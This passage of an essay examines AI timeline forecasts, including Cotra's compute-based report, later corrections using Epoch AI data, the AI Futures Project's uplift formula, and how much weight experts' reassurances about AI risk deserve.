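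Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a dialogue and invented Open Philanthropy's lines, but one of them is a good reply. If the method Cotra described would work, the computation it needs is at least a soft upper limit on what general AI requires, and a better method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that the method would probably fail. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. He conceded that there was "some justice" in the reply, since he was calling the forecast both uninformative and too late. He concluded that the estimate was not very informative, and that he separately expected general AI to come sooner.

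In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that two of its conclusions don't depend on many of its estimates. Models would probably reach a size comparable to the human brain within a decade or so, and if the trends continued, even the most extreme requirements would probably become affordable this century. On his blog Cold Takes, he put the odds of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, based mainly on Cotra's report.

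This reply is good as long as scaling keeps working. So far it has, and the best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4. But Yudkowsky's guess was about the GPT design with the training methods of 2021, and laboratories have since added large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody has trained a pure text predictor the size of a brain, so the narrowest version of his claim remains untested.

### Grading the forecasts

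Most of the forecast dates are still in the future, but the forecasts' inputs can now be checked against what has happened. Astral Codex Ten bases this comparison on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of it. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

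Both forecasters expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, which was impressive in 2020. They didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

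Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other part of the model. She took it mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. That assumption explains only part of the error, since effective compute would still have grown less than fivefold a year at the study's rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

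Some readers noticed early that the model's assumed rate of algorithmic progress was a weak point. One of them, nost, objected that the elaborate model depended on one or two guesses, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts it as a good sign that correcting so few inputs produces a date in line with current opinion. This agreement is a good reason to think Cotra's structure was sensible, but it is only agreement between forecasts. If general AI has not arrived by 2040, people will conclude that the corrections were wrong.

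The premise that no new idea was needed held up less well than the formula. According to Astral Codex Ten, the trend has had only one important bend since Cotra's report, when models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024, and that bend was too small to refute her. But it came from a change of method. Yudkowsky was right that researchers look for methods that need less computation and don't simply wait for the hardware. He was also right about the direction of Cotra's error, though the cause was mainly faster progress within deep learning, not the replacement of deep learning that he had expected.

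### Forecasts in 2026

Astral Codex Ten puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who think the current approach will fail. The AAAI's survey suggests this group is large.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, still uses a version of the compute formula. Its August 2026 update forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group no longer relies on the brain to set *R*. It extrapolates from three current trends and works out the effective compute at which each would reach the milestone:

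- the length of software task that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR
- the leading company's revenue
- coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI

The group trusts the uplift method most and offers a simple version of it. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

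Kokotajlo, one of the group's three forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that the doubling time is five months and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20. This gives 21 months. The other figures for current uplift that the group mentions lead to quite different dates, even with the rest of his estimates unchanged:

| Uplift now | Where the figure comes from | Months to wait | Date reached |
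|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of that range | 44 | Spring 2030 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, the dates in the table span less than three years, while the forecasts of 2020 were decades apart, because on an exponential trend this fast, even large disagreements about the present change the projected date only a little.

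The group also compared its 2025 scenario with events and found that progress had been 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from the similar dates his different methods give. This agreement is weak support because the same people chose the inputs, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model too confident and lowered its probabilities from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

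These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company slowing it down. The milestone is also narrower than general AI. An Automated Coder would replace programmers, and the group gives separate, later dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reached a somewhat later date from similar evidence. It extrapolated METR's trend, with task lengths doubling every 170 days, and estimated that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. By then, growth in compute would probably be slowing.

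The AI Futures Project has also begun to doubt the basis of these methods, calling it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines ability. Effective compute has meaning only relative to some measure of ability, since researchers calculate algorithmic gains by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same score. One number was a fair summary only while laboratories put nearly all their compute into pretraining.

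### From a date to a danger

The argument from narrowness was reassuring because it made general AI seem remote. Compute-based forecasts undermine that reassurance even if the most aggressive of them are wrong. In 2015 Ng thought an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Cotra's 2020 report, whose timeline now looks too long, gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within eleven years and an almost 80% chance within the century. Either probability is high enough to justify starting work that takes decades.

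But the formula contains nothing about harm. A system could meet every definition of general AI and still do only what its users ask. For such a system to be dangerous, people would have to give it some way to act in the world, and it would have to pursue ends that most people would oppose, whether its own or a malicious user's, without anyone stopping it in time. Those claims need evidence about how the systems behave and who controls them, which a chart of training compute doesn't provide.

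The 2016 Stanford panel had found no cause for concern partly because no machine had long-term goals of its own. Branwen connects scaling to such goals in an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that a model trained to predict human text learns to imitate people who have goals, because text is full of such people. On this argument, the model will behave as an agent itself if it has the right prompt and some way to act. Branwen's example is SayCan, a robot that used a language model to plan its actions. Asked to bring someone a can of Coke, it worked out the steps and often succeeded. Branwen suggests that removing text about people from the training data might not prevent this, because treating a thing as if it had a goal is a useful shortcut for predicting many natural systems, such as a river flowing downhill.

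This weakens the panel's reassurance about goals, though less than scaling weakened its reassurance about generality. A robot that fetches a drink on request gets its goal from the person who asked. It is a separate question whether training also produces goals that persist without a request, and Branwen admits that nobody can say in advance how much or what kind of data would produce agency.

The date still matters to people who expect danger, because it limits how long they have to prepare. But they could know that the danger was growing without knowing the date. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a joke, a "Moore's Law of Mad Science" by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew this was true, we couldn't say when the world would end, because we don't know today's minimum.

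### What the experts' reassurances were worth

*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the comments of experts who played down AI risk "meaningless", because those experts would have said the same things in public whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. Branwen treats the comments as phatic, made to be sociable rather than to inform, like remarks about the weather. Branwen compares them with a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the atomic bomb, titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which appeared after Britain had begun work on the bomb.

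The charge is easy to state in terms of probability:

odds after hearing an expert = odds before × P(reassurance if AI is near) / P(reassurance if AI is far)

If experts would reassure the public equally often whether general AI were near or far off, a listener should learn nothing from their reassurance. Suppose instead that nine experts in ten would be reassuring if it were far off, and six in ten if it were near. Reassurance from an expert would then be two thirds as likely in the second case as in the first, and a listener who began with a 50% probability that general AI is near should lower it only to 40%.

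The best answer to Branwen is that the experts gave reasons that other people could check. Brooks described the custom work that each new problem took, and he was right about the systems of 2017. Marcus listed the built-in structure he thought AI would need, and GPT-3 counted against part of the list. Their claims carried information because they could be shown to be wrong. The skeptics also had the stronger argument in earlier years. Branwen had been "highly skeptical" of scaling in 2004, because nobody then had a general algorithm that could use more compute. Forecasts of imminent AI also had a poor record. Moravec's forecast for 2010 failed, and in 1999 the teenage Yudkowsky had named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would transcend human intelligence.

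This answer supports the experts' account of their own field, but not their view of the future. A good description of what systems could do in 2016 supported only a claim about that year, but Ng and the Stanford panel used such descriptions to reassure people about the decades ahead. As Astral Codex Ten points out, those who relaxed after finding a flaw in Cotra's model made a similar mistake, because an uncertain forecast can be too late as easily as too early. The evidence so far suggests that Cotra's forecast was too late.

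Branwen asked anyone still certain that general AI was decades away, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" Few of the people who offered reassurance in the 2010s had answered that question. Chollet later answered it with his criterion about tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.
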